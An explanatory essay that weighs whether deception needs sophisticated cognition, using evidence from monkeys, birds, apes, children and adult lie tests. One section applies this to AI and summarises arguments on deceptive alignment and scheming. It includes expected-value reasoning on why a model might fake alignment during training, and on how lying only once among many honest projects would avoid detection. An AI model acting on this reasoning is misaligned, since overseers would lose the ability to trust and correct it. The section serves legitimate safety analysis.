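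In 499 follows, 25 calls passed the test. Low-ranking monkeys, who cannot push others off the food, made 24 of them. They called more when the bananas were on three platforms or fewer, where high-ranking monkeys could guard them more easily. The caller was within two metres of a platform with food in 20 of the 25 cases, compared with about 11 expected from the time callers spent there. Contrary to one prediction, the monkeys did not call more when there was less food.

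At least one monkey fled in ten of the 25 cases, and the caller probably got more to eat in seven of those, which is often enough to give it good reason to keep calling. Wheeler suggested that a monkey might call once during a tense meal, see the others jump off the platform, get a banana and come to associate calling with food. He thought stress might also trigger the calls directly, in which case the monkey would not need to learn anything.

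Later studies tested the stress explanation. *Competition-induced stress does not explain deceptive alarm calling in tufted capuchin monkeys* (Wheeler, Tiddi and Heistermann, 2014) found no link between false alarms and stress hormones. *Feeling anxious?* (Kean, Tiddi and colleagues) measured anxiety by how often the monkeys scratched themselves, because drugs that reduce anxiety also reduce scratching. Eight of the 13 wild monkeys gave false alarms. These eight scratched 0.45 times a minute at the platforms and 0.26 times a minute the rest of the time. The monkeys that never called also scratched more at the platforms, so anxiety could not be the whole explanation. Kean and colleagues concluded that capuchins probably have to be anxious to give the call, and that what they have learned from earlier calls may also affect whether they do. They left open whether a caller intends to make the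 others move, which would be first-order intentionality on Dennett's scale.

A similar study of golden snub-nosed monkeys, *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, found more apparently false alarms when competition for food was high, but warned that the call might only express distress. Great tits behave much like Wheeler's capuchins. In an experiment by Anders Møller that Wheeler describes, they gave false alarms around competitors they could not easily drive off, but not around subordinates, and gave more of them when the food was in one place. If a songbird gives false alarms in the same circumstances as a monkey, those alarms are poor evidence of what the monkey's larger brain is for.

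### Are these tactics too narrow to count?

Defenders of the view that deception is demanding can accept all these findings and reply that each animal has only one trick. Drongos scare others away from food, cuttlefish imitate females only when onlookers are arranged in one particular way, and capuchins may not be able to give a false alarm unless they are anxious. Apes seem to vary their methods much more. In Whiten and Byrne's catalogue, chimpanzees hide things, distract others, feign friendliness and suppress their own expressions. Learned association can explain why an animal repeats a trick that worked, but it poorly explains how an animal finds a suitable trick in a situation it has never met.

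The reply is a good one, but it relies on a catalogue that combines many observers' records of many chimpanzees, and each chimpanzee might have learned only a trick or two. Drongos are also less limited than the reply suggests. According to the University of Cape Town, Flower recorded them robbing more than 25 species of bird, as well as meerkats, by false alarm, force or both. They used false alarms most often to get small, low-value items from larger species, which were better at defending their food. Byrne himself came to think that most primate records need only quick learning and a good memory, which makes the difference between a drongo and a baboon one of degree. Experiments on what apes, monkeys and ravens know about other minds are a more direct test than the catalogue.

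The consequences of a failed deception may matter more than how many tricks an animal has. A drongo whose false alarm fails loses very little and can try another call twenty minutes later. A young baboon that fails to fool a dominant male may get bitten, so it can't safely learn by making dozens of attempts. Foresight is most valuable when failure is dangerous and the deceiver gets few chances.

Victims can also make deception harder. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, note that capuchins often ignore alarms given around contested food. Siberian jays that intrude on a neighbouring territory give false warnings to get at food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded warnings to the resident breeders, who fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their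 own group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. A neighbour would have to earn the breeders' trust, or pass for a bird they trusted, before its warnings worked as well. Flower and colleagues expected that species able to recognise individual drongos could learn to distrust a particular bird whichever call it used. The animal evidence shows that deception takes little cognitive effort when the victim can't check the signal or remember who gave it, but gives much less reason to think so when the victim can do both.

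### The argument for AI systems

An AI system might learn to mislead people the way a capuchin learns to give false alarms. Developers often train models by having people rate their answers and reinforcing the highly rated ones. If raters sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to an admission of ignorance, training will reinforce confident wrong answers. The model need not represent what the raters believe, and it isn't pursuing a goal of its own, so this would not be strategic deception.

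The better-known argument does concern strategic deception, and it starts from highly capable systems instead of simple ones. It holds that a system able to do very useful work already has almost everything it needs to deceive on purpose. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out an early version. They imagined a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the objective its developers had in mind. Such a model would have reason to act as if it shared the developers' objective under three conditions:

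1. Its own objective extends past the next update to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so that it matters to the model what happens later.
2. It can represent the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training will stop or because of something it does itself.

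A small calculation shows why pretending would then make sense. Suppose the model could gain 1 unit of whatever it wants by openly pursuing its objective today, after which the developers would notice and change the objective. If it instead behaves as they wish, it gains nothing today but has a probability $q$ of getting through training unchanged and then gaining 100 units. Pretending has a higher expected gain whenever $100q > 1$, so a 2% chance is enough. A system that can plan a research project can compare these two options.

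Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a similar list of requirements. The model must understand that it is in training and how that training works. It must have goals that reach beyond the "episode", the period over which training directly rewards or penalises its behaviour, and it must seek reward as a way for itself or other AI systems to gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at roughly 25% if developers used the training methods of the time to build sufficiently advanced systems that had goals and understood their situation. He evidently did not think that a model able to make the inference would necessarily scheme.

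In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that deception is unlikely to be a separate skill. If misleading the developers would serve a system's objective, he reasoned, that is a fact about the world, and a general problem-solver is good at finding and using such facts. Training a system out of particular lies would leave this general ability in place. On this view, deception would not depend on a special faculty that might develop late, as theory of mind may have in primates.

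The conclusion that AI systems will not be very useful before they can deceive follows from these arguments only if useful work itself requires the listed conditions. This is most plausible for planning and for knowledge of how developers train and test models, which a system would pick up from reading about AI. It is least plausible for goals, because a system could carry out a month-long project on instruction without caring what happens to its own objective afterwards. Whether it would come to care depends on what training makes a system want, and the evidence from drongos and chimpanzees is of little help there.

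Deciding to deceive is also easier than doing it well. A model that misreports its results has to make the false report fit the code, the data and whatever else the overseers can examine. If each false report has a 2% chance of exposure, the chance that 100 of them all go unnoticed is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. Repeated deception therefore seems hard to do competently, because the deceiver has to be careful every time. But a system that can plan could work honestly on 99 projects and lie only on the one that mattered most to its goal, which would give it a 98% chance of escaping notice.

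## What a deceiver has to understand about other minds

Suppose a low-ranking monkey mates where the dominant male can't see him. He may be following a rule about behaviour, such as "keep away from the dominant male", or he may be using a model of the dominant male's mind to work out what that male can see and will believe. As with the baboon ME, the behaviour looks the same either way. He can learn the rule by trial and error, but the model requires some theory of mind. Deception is therefore much more demanding if it depends on such models than if rules are usually enough.

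Bennett (1988), in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, described the difference using two imaginary animals, Agent and Patience. Agent does something, A, and Patience responds with P, which suits him. If Agent thinks only about behaviour, he needs one belief:

- If I do A, Patience will do P.

If he thinks about her mind, he needs two:

- If I do A, Patience will come to be in mental state M.
- If Patience is in state M, she will do P.

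Bennett would credit Agent with the second pair only if the single belief explained his behavior less simply, which Bennett thought was rare. If Patience usually leaves Agent alone when he keeps quiet, he can connect the two without considering what she hears. A completely new trick would not settle the question either, because an animal with no experience linking the trick to its result could succeed only by luck.

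Modelling what a rival can see takes fewer links than learning separate rules once there are enough signs and actions to connect. Suppose a chimpanzee knows four signs that a rival can't see it (a closed door, a screen, a turned back and darkness) and has three things worth doing unseen (taking food, mating and hiding a tool). It would need $4 \times 3 = 12$ rules to connect each sign directly to each action. If every sign instead led to the idea "he can't see this", and that idea led to every action, it would need only $4 + 3 = 7$ links. A fifth sign would add one link instead of three. Whiten made a similar argument in the 1990s. However, the intermediate idea need not be about a mind. The physical notion of line of sight that Bennett suggested for the baboon behind the rock, "nothing lies between his eyes and the food", would also require only seven links.

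Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, looked for simpler explanations of all the leading evidence and concluded that none of it was convincing. One of her examples was the baboon that groomed a male and then snatched his antelope carcass. This could have been a coincidence, or the female could have learned by association that snatching worked when the owner was lying down and failed when he was upright. She could also have reasoned that it is safer to take food from an animal that is lying back, without treating his posture as a sign of what he was thinking. This last explanation credits the baboon with a good deal of intelligence, so evidence that an animal reasons about its companions isn't enough to show that it reasons about their minds.

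The only experiment on deliberate deception in primates available to Heyes was also ambiguous. In 1979, Woodruff and Premack let four chimpanzees see where food was hidden. One trainer shared any food he found. Another, in different clothes, did not, and the chimpanzee was rewarded only if this trainer chose the wrong container. Heyes reports that after 120 trials all four chimpanzees indicated an empty container to the competitive trainer. *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2006) reports a weaker result for the same experiment, in which only two learned even to withhold the right answer. On either account, the chimpanzees had plenty of time to learn that pointing at the food in front of a person in those clothes earned no reward.

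Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, who worked on many of the later experiments, argued against the sceptics that learned rules are little help in new situations, where understanding another's goal still works (Call and Tomasello 2008). In *Research report 2006*, they also complained that sceptics suggested a new rule for each result, usually without evidence that the animals had ever had the experience needed to learn it (Tomasello and Call 2006). Experimenters therefore tried to design situations in which no plausible rule would give the right answer.

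### Macaques that hide by keeping their distance

Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015), in *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, studied how macaques avoid being caught mating by the alpha male. They watched two captive groups of rhesus macaques and two of long-tailed macaques for 567 hours in outdoor enclosures with screens. Some screens were solid, some were partly transparent, and one had peepholes through which a hidden monkey could watch the others. The researchers moved most of the screens so that the monkeys could not simply learn that a particular spot was safe.

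Of 965 sexual interactions between females and males other than the alpha, only 14 took place near a screen, six on the side hidden from the alpha male and eight on the side he could see. Both partners instead moved away from him, typically to about five metres further off than usual. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues concluded that the monkeys had probably learned to keep their distance, which doesn't require understanding what he sees. In the wild, distance also makes it more likely that a bush or a rock will block his view, so an observer could easily mistake keeping away for deliberate hiding.

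The experiment does not show that macaques cannot take another's perspective, since the same team had found that long-tailed macaques do so when competing for food. Hiding two animals at once may be harder, or the monkeys may have ended up behind a screen by accident too rarely to discover its use. They might also have had little reason to hide, since the researchers seldom saw another monkey attack a mating couple. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues doubted this, because in their earlier studies alpha males had reacted aggressively to about half of the rhesus matings they could see and a quarter of the long-tailed ones.

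### Chimpanzees competing for food

Chimpanzees did badly in early experiments on whether they understood what others can see. They begged for food as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from one without. Brian Hare and his co-workers suspected that the tests were unnatural because chimpanzees had to cooperate with humans over food, which they mostly compete for. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call et al., 2000), they therefore put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. In the most important trials, both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. Subordinates went for the hidden piece more often. The researchers sometimes gave subordinates a short head start, so that they had to choose before the dominant entered and could not simply react to its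 movements.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, repeated the work in eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. The subordinate chimpanzees again ended up with more of the hidden food, but did not reliably go for it first. Only the first choice bears on what a chimpanzee knows, because a subordinate choosing at random would also end up with more of the hidden food. If the dominant takes any food it sees and then leaves, such a subordinate will get the visible piece about half the time and the hidden piece nearly always, since the dominant isn't looking for it.

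Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also criticised how the first team scored the choices. After each trial, two experimenters had agreed on which way the animal seemed to be heading, with no video or independent check. The chimpanzees in the repeat study often walked over one piece of food on their way to the rival's door, so Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli counted only reaching for or touching food. Some subordinates tended to approach the hidden food first, but they were no more attracted to barriers that blocked the rival's view than to barriers that didn't. They may simply have felt safer near a barrier.

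In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello again found the preference for hidden food, but only in some layouts of the testing space. They suggested that the layout affected how intense the competition was, and so which strategy the subordinate used. This may explain why the two laboratories disagreed. A chimpanzee may therefore understand what a rival sees and still not act on it, which makes failures in these tests hard to interpret.

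The later experiments were harder to explain by a liking for barriers. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, tested nine subordinates in 33 pairings with dominant animals. An experimenter hid fruit behind one of two cloth bags while the subordinate watched. Sometimes the dominant saw this too, sometimes its door was closed, and sometimes it saw the fruit hidden but didn't see the experimenter later move it to the other bag. When the subordinate chose, it always saw two bags, one with fruit behind it, and a closed door. Subordinates got more of the fruit when the dominant had not seen where it ended up. Their success didn't change over the four sessions, so they don't seem to have been learning a cue during the experiment.

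A second experiment, with eight subordinates, tested whether they kept track of who had seen what. One dominant watched the fruit being hidden, and the experimenters sometimes replaced that dominant with another that had not watched. Seven subordinates did better against the newcomer, and none did better against the original dominant. However, when a third experiment gave nine subordinates a choice between fruit the dominant had seen being hidden and fruit it had not, they showed no reliable preference. The researchers thought having two pieces had changed the competition, since a subordinate might hope to get both. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

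These tests did not rule out a simple explanation called the "evil eye" hypothesis, in which a dominant might stare at food so menacingly that subordinates later avoid it. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) tested it with a game described in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*. Two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three buckets, two of which held food. Both had seen one piece hidden, but only the subject had seen the other. When the competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight, the subject tended to avoid the bucket both knew about, which the competitor had probably emptied. When the subject chose first, it had no such reason to avoid it. If the competitor's stare had put the subject off, the order of choosing should not have mattered.

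The 2006 experiments came closest to deception, because the chimpanzees could affect what their rival saw. The rival was a human sitting in a booth with a piece of banana on either side of him. He pulled a piece away if he caught the chimpanzee going for it. Eight chimpanzees took part in three tests:

- The experimenter turned his face towards one piece and his chest towards the other. The chimpanzees went for the piece on the chest side in 67% of their approaches, even though his arms were closer to it.
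- The experimenter looked straight ahead, with a transparent panel on one side and an opaque one on the other. The group had no reliable preference for the opaque side, because some animals disliked the opaque panel even when nobody was there. When the researchers left out the two with the strongest dislike, the other six did prefer it.
- One side had a solid barrier, and the other had a barrier of the same total area with a gap in the middle. The chimpanzees chose the solid barrier in 77% of their approaches.

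The split barrier tested whether the chimpanzees were following the rule "go where you can't see his face". A chimpanzee could avoid seeing the man's face behind either barrier, but only the solid one hid the chimpanzee from him. The chimpanzees also did not prefer the larger of two barriers when neither blocked his view. In these three tests, he took the food away whichever side they chose, so rewards could not have taught them to hide.

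Some chimpanzees first moved one to three metres away from the food before circling back to it. They did this in about 15% of trials in the first two tests, but never when the man was absent, and never in the third test, where moving away first would not have helped. Hare and colleagues thought the chimpanzees might have been hiding their attempt to hide, but the evidence comes from few approaches by a handful of animals. The researchers could not tell whether the chimpanzees meant to mislead the man about where they were going or only to conceal their approach.

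### Seeing, or an unblocked line

Bennett's physical notion of line of sight would still explain most of these results, without the chimpanzees attributing any experience of seeing to a rival. To distinguish between these explanations, Heyes had proposed letting chimpanzees look through two pairs of goggles, one clear and one opaque, that differed only in colour from the outside. When a person then put on one pair, a chimpanzee could tell whether the person could see only by remembering its own experience of looking through that pair.

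*The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) reports two tests using objects that chimpanzees had first found to be see-through or opaque, but that later all looked opaque to them. The chimpanzees did not use this experience when following a person's gaze, but they did when competing for food. Karg and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees can use their own experience to infer what a competitor sees. A sceptic could still say that the chimpanzees had learned a fact about the objects, namely which ones let a line of sight through, but this is close to what most people mean by knowing that somebody can see.

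Ravens have passed a similar test. They hide food and steal each other's stores, so a raven that hides food in view of another is likely to lose it. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (2016), Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner first taught ravens to look through a peephole into the next room. Then they let each raven store food while a loudspeaker in that room played the sounds of another raven. The ravens stored food as if they were alone when the peephole was closed, but when it was open they protected their food as they would with a visible rival, for example by finishing quickly and returning less often to the hiding place.

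The ravens could not have been responding to a rival's gaze, since there was no rival to see. The sounds alone can't explain their behaviour either, because the ravens heard them in both cases. The ravens had found that the peephole showed them the next room, and they treated it as though it would also show their room to a bird next door. They were generalising from their own experience, as in the goggles test, though they may have understood this only as a fact about holes.

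In *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* (2012), Elske van der Vaart, Rineke Verbrugge and Charlotte Hemelrijk showed how much food-hiding birds might do without reasoning about rivals. Western scrub jays, members of the crow family, often move their food later if another bird watched them hide it. The researchers built a computer model in which a simulated jay did not know what the watcher knew. Being watched, especially by a dominant bird, caused it stress, which gave it an urge to hide more food. It also forgot some hiding places, and failing to find food there added to its stress. The simulated jay moved its food in much the same patterns as real jays did, depending on whether another bird had watched, how dominant that bird was and how close to it the food lay.

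A model like this shows that a pattern of behaviour doesn't require mind-reading, but it doesn't show that real birds lack the ability. In 2013, James Thom and Nicola Clayton tested the model's main assumption, that stress makes jays hide more food. They confirmed that jays move food they were watched hiding, but found no evidence that stress makes them hide more. The model's explanation of the jays' behaviour therefore looks doubtful, and the model was not designed to explain the behaviour of ravens.

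Chimpanzees may not have a general idea of what others perceive. In *Chimpanzees do not take into account what others can hear*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello found that subordinates in a modified version of the food competition ignored whether the dominant had heard where the food went. Alicia Melis and colleagues had reported in 2006 that chimpanzees reaching for a human competitor's food preferred a quiet route to a noisy one. Avoiding noise at the moment of stealing is easier than remembering what a rival heard earlier, so both results could be right.

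### Hiding missiles from people who aren't there

Santino, a chimpanzee who lived at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, is a well-known example of planned deception. He threw stones and pieces of concrete at visitors, usually after a noisy display. Since 1997, keepers had found the missiles he collected in advance, in plain view on the shore of his island. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (Osvath and Karvonen, 2012) describes his behaviour at the start of the 2010 season. On the first day, he displayed three times, and each time the guide moved the group back before he could throw. When the group returned about three hours later, he walked calmly towards them holding two pieces of concrete, stopped to bite an apple, and threw from close range.

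The next day, the visitors backed away from two more displays. After they had left, Santino carried a heap of hay from indoors to a spot near the visitors' area and placed missiles under it. An hour later, he sat beside the hay until the group approached and then threw without displaying first. Nobody had seen him hide a missile before. Over the season, the researchers recovered 46 missiles, 35 of them concealed (15 under hay, 18 behind logs and two behind a rock). Santino never displayed before throwing from a hiding place, but he displayed before seven of the eight throws or attempted throws with visible missiles.

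Osvath and Karvonen calculated that hiding 35 of 46 missiles was very unlikely to be chance. The calculation overstates the evidence because it treats every missile as a separate decision, although Santino could carry several at once. The sequence of events on those first two days is more convincing. Even so, Osvath and Karvonen wrote that, strictly speaking, Santino's behaviour did not imply a theory of mind. He might only have remembered that people back away from a displaying chimpanzee and don't react to objects behind hay. The difficult part of his deception was preparing for people who were out of sight, which takes foresight and self-control more than an understanding of other minds.

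### Knowing and believing

A chimpanzee can safely take food if it knows a rival hasn't seen the food. A deceiver that wants the rival to go to the wrong place has to think about what the rival will believe. Psychologists test this ability with stories such as the Sally-Anne task (see *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*). Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. A child who expects Sally to look in the basket understands that Sally's belief is false. A child who thinks only about where the marble is will say the box. A child who understands only that Sally doesn't know where the marble is has no reason to prefer either container.

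In the second experiment of *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe* (Kaminski and colleagues, 2008), a competitor saw the experimenter hide the food but missed a later move. Six-year-old children used the competitor's mistake to guess which bucket would still contain the better food, but the chimpanzees did not. For about a decade, the paper's title summed up the usual view of what apes understand.

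For *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues switched to a test from infant research that measures where a subject looks before anything happens (Bugnyar 2017, *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*). Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched films in which a person in an ape costume hid from a man, or hid an object from him. While the man was away, the costumed person changed the hiding place and then left. When the man returned, an eye-tracker recorded which of the two places the apes looked at first. In one experiment, 17 of the 22 apes that looked at either place looked first at the one where the man would wrongly expect to find what he wanted. In the other, 20 of 30 did. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 about 2% of the time, and one at least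 as uneven as 20 to 10 about 10%.

Heyes replied that simple features of the films, such as movements and colours, might have drawn the apes' attention. Krupenye and colleagues showed apes a version with moving shapes instead of people, and the apes did not look at the corresponding place. Apes might still have used a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them". In 2019, Kano and colleagues combined the false-belief film with the goggles idea. In their film, a man watched from behind a barrier that looked solid, but some apes had earlier learned that it was see-through up close. Only the apes that had experienced it as opaque expected him to look in the wrong place. The apes could not have told the two cases apart by watching the man, which makes the simplest version of the rule unlikely.

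In 2020, Daniel Horschler, Evan MacLean and Laurie Santos questioned whether non-human primates represent others' beliefs, arguing that simpler accounts could explain the existing results. One alternative is that primates track whether another individual is aware of a fact, and expect nothing in particular of an individual who has lost that awareness. In their 2019 experiment with rhesus macaques, a person watched fruit go into a box. While her view was blocked, the fruit left the box and returned to it, so her belief about its location remained true. The monkeys nevertheless seemed to stop expecting her to reach for that box, as if they had registered that she had missed something without working out what she would still believe.

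The test that the apes passed has been hard to replicate in humans. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated a famous version with 160 two-year-olds in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, and two of the original researchers took part. Only about half of the toddlers looked towards the place where the person was about to act, even when predicting this did not require considering her beliefs. If so many children do not anticipate the action, the test cannot show much about their understanding of belief. The apes' films were different and more dramatic, so this does not overturn the ape results, but it is a good reason not to rely on looking patterns alone.

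Other tests require the ape to act. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) had a person try to open a box that had held an object he wanted. Apes distinguished between a person who knew that the object had moved and one who did not. They may have needed to understand only that the second person was ignorant, not that he held a false belief, since someone who missed the move probably still wants the object whatever he believes about it. More recent work also best supports an understanding of ignorance. Townrow and Krupenye (2025) reported that three bonobos pointed to hidden food more often, and more quickly, when their human partner had not seen where it was.

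Apes therefore seem able to withhold information deliberately, by keeping out of sight or by taking advantage of what a rival didn't see. The evidence that they deliberately create false beliefs in others is much weaker, and none of these experiments on belief involved an ape misleading anyone. On Dennett's scale, keeping a rival from seeing something is second-order, so a deceiver can have some theory of mind without the kind that children need to pass the Sally-Anne task.

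### When children start to lie

Children begin to lie before most of them pass false-belief tests, which they usually do at about four. For *Emergence of Lying in Very Young Children* (2013), Angela Evans and Kang Lee asked 65 two- and three-year-olds not to peek at a toy, then left them alone with it. About 80% peeked. Most of the two-year-olds who had peeked admitted it, but denials became more common with age. Most of the children who lied gave themselves away by naming the toy when the experimenter asked what it might be. Children with better executive function, the ability to hold back impulses and keep a goal in mind, were more likely to lie even after allowing for age.

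A two-year-old who says "no" when asked about peeking may have learned only that "no" prevents trouble, which would make the denial a tactic like a capuchin's false alarm. The follow-up questions are harder, because the child has to work out what someone who had not peeked would know. In a 2008 study of children aged three to eight, Victoria Talwar and Lee found that the first denial was related to understanding that someone can have a false belief. Keeping the lie going was related to understanding beliefs about beliefs, such as what the experimenter thinks the child knows.

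Across the research as a whole, the connection is weaker than these results suggest. Jennifer Lee and Kana Imuta's *Lying and Theory of Mind* (2021) combined 81 studies of nearly 8,000 children and found a correlation of roughly 0.2 between theory of mind and lying. Differences in theory of mind therefore account for only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in lying. The correlation probably understates how much the ability to lie depends on understanding minds, because a child may know how to lie but choose not to, and a single test of either theory of mind or lying is a noisy measure.

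Xiao Pan Ding, Henry Wellman and colleagues tested whether learning about other people's minds leads children to lie in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). They chose three-year-olds who never lied in a game where they could keep a treat by misleading an adult about where it was. Some children then had several training sessions on mental states, including how people come to have mistaken beliefs, while the others learned about physical concepts. Afterwards, the children trained on mental states lied much more often than the others, and the difference remained more than a month later.

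This is the best evidence in the dispute that understanding minds helps a deceiver, because the researchers changed the children's understanding and saw their deception change. But the sample was small, and the training was closely related to the game. Children who spent weeks hearing about people who look in the wrong place may have taken this as a hint about how to win.

*Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018), a later study by Ding and colleagues, suggests that experience can have the same effect. Children just under three played a similar game ten times a day for ten days. Nearly all started by telling the adult where the treat was, but by the end most were systematically misleading the adult, without any training. Children with better theory of mind and executive function learned to deceive sooner. The children needed up to 100 attempts, similar to the 120 that Woodruff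 and Premack's chimpanzees had. Theory of mind may therefore help partly by letting a deceiver succeed after a few attempts instead of a hundred.

### How much effort lying takes adults

In the Sheffield lie test, a common laboratory task for timing adults' lies, people answer simple questions about themselves by pressing "yes" or "no", and a colour on the screen tells them whether to answer truthfully or lie. *Lying Takes Time* (2017), by Kristina Suchotzki, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues, combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants. People took longer to lie than to tell the truth. The difference was about one standard deviation, a large effect in psychology, and it remained after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In such tasks, the gap is often around a fifth of a second.

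Most psychologists explain the effort of lying by saying that the true answer comes to mind first, and the liar has to suppress it and choose another. An ape keeping its face still makes the same kind of effort, which has little to do with theory of mind. Participants in these experiments lie because the experimenter told them to, and the experimenter knows which answers are false. They don't have to convince anyone, so they don't need to consider what anyone believes. The task is closer to following the instruction "press the opposite button". It probably leaves out the hardest part of a real lie, making it believable, and also what makes many real lies easy, the liar's choice of what to lie about.

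Preparation makes lying less demanding. In *Cues to Deception* (2003), a review of how liars behave, Bella DePaulo and colleagues found that people took longer to begin an unplanned lie than a truthful answer, but started a planned lie slightly sooner. When Bram Van Bockstaele and colleagues (2012) had some people lie in 75% of the trials of a Sheffield lie test, lying became easier for them. The benefit lasted into a later phase only for the questions they had practised, so they had stored particular false answers that they could retrieve almost as easily as true ones, rather than becoming better liars in general.

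The delay also doesn't mean that people are honest by default. Nils Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues (2019) combined experiments that pushed people to decide intuitively, for instance by hurrying them, when they could lie for money. Relying on intuition made people lie more when the victim was abstract, such as the experimenter's budget, but made no clear difference when lying would hurt a particular person. Falsely reporting a six on a die roll that nobody can check requires no story and no thought about what anyone believes, and for many people it seems to take less effort than resisting the money.

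The measured mental effort comes mostly from lies that someone has to invent on the spot, keep consistent and defend against questions. To answer a suspicious listener, a liar must work out what an honest person would know, and adjust as the listener's suspicions change. Two-year-olds who deny peeking fail at this stage. A deceiver can avoid most of this work by staying silent, giving a prepared answer, making a claim that nobody can check, or repeating a habit that has always succeeded, as the macaques do when they keep their distance.

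## Whether primates with larger brains deceive more

Even if most deceivers use learned rules, large-brained species might still deceive more often because they can remember more rules. Three analyses address whether they do. All rely mostly on the field records that Whiten and Byrne gathered from other primatologists, but they point to different conclusions about how much brain size matters.

### Neocortex volume and deception

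Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, looked for a social benefit that could explain why monkeys and apes have large brains. Psychologists had tested most abilities in only a few species, usually in laboratories, whereas the records of deception covered all the major branches of the primates. According to the University of St Andrews press release *Monkeying around* (2004), researchers had no simple way to measure social intelligence, so Byrne and Corp used deception as a measure of social skill. A link with brain size would support a social explanation for large brains whether or not deception is harder than other social behaviour.

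Byrne and Corp used records made up to 1990, and only those of free-ranging animals. They accepted every incident that the original observer thought was tactical deception. They then adjusted the number of records for observer effort and compared the result with brain measurements. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2004) gives the number of species as 18 in *Machiavellian Monkeys*.

Researchers often measure how much a species has been studied by counting published papers. Suppose primatologists have published 200 papers on one species and 40 on another, and that primates in general have one record of deception for every ten papers. We would then expect 20 records for the first species and 4 for the second. If there are actually 20 and 7, the second species has the higher deception rate, although it has fewer records.

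Byrne and Corp found that neocortex volume predicted the deception rate well. According to New Scientist's *Sneakiest primates have biggest brains* (2004), bush babies and lemurs, which have a small neocortex, were among the least deceptive species, while macaques and great apes were the most deceptive. Lefebvre's *Primate encephalization* (2012), a review of 26 comparative studies, reports that the link held for both absolute and relative neocortex size, so it is less likely to depend on one choice of brain measure.

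Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group size had a significant effect on deception. Large animals have more of every kind of brain tissue, so if deception increased with body size, the size of the rest of the brain should have predicted it too. If deception depended mainly on having many companions to deceive, group size should have predicted it. Zimmer took the results to mean that deception doesn't just arise opportunistically in big groups.

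Eighteen species are too few to support that conclusion firmly. In a sample of 18, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation between deception and group size were 0.30, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than three-quarters of the time. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, found a correlation of 0.30 in a larger sample, so Byrne and Corp may have had too little data to detect one. The contrast between the neocortex and the rest of the brain also calls for caution, because the two volumes rise together across species, and finding a significant effect for one but not the other doesn't establish that their effects differ.

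Byrne attributed the result mainly to quick learning and knowledge of companions, which is also how he explains most of the records. The same abilities would help an animal choose a good ally, and he told New Scientist he was sure that a measure of cooperative skill would have given a similar result.

### How cooperation can favour deceivers

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, argued that cooperation makes deception rewarding. Many animals cooperate only with partners that cooperate in return, so a cheat gets more help if it can hide its cheating.

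Their model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by not helping, although both do better if both help. In each round, an animal can pay a cost $c$ to give its partner a benefit $b$, or do nothing. The population contains three types:

- Conditional cooperators help partners who help, and try to refuse those who don't.
- Honest defectors never help and make no attempt to hide it.
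- Tactical deceivers never help either, but they pay a cost $d$ to conceal this.

Conditional cooperators mistakenly help honest defectors in a proportion $s$ of their encounters. They also fail to notice a deceiver's cheating with probability $q$. A deceiver therefore gets help if the cooperator misses the cheating, or notices it but helps by mistake, which happens with probability $q + (1-q)s = q + s - qs$.

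When a deceiver is rare and almost everyone else is a conditional cooperator, the average payoffs per round are:

- Conditional cooperator: $b - c$
- Tactical deceiver: $b(q + s - qs) - d$
- Honest defector: $bs$

McNally and Jackson illustrated the model with $b = 1.5$, $c = 0.5$ and $s = 0.2$. This example adds an assumed loss of $d = 0.1$ per round for deceiving. A cooperator earns $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ per round, and an honest defector earns $1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.3$. If 80% of a deceiver's cheating goes unnoticed, it gets help in $0.8 + 0.2 - 0.16 = 84\%$ of rounds and earns $1.5 \times 0.84 - 0.1 = 1.16$, more than a cooperator, so deceivers spread. If only half goes unnoticed, the deceiver gets help in 60% of rounds and earns 0.8, so deceivers die out. Deceivers and cooperators earn the same when two-thirds of the cheating goes unnoticed.

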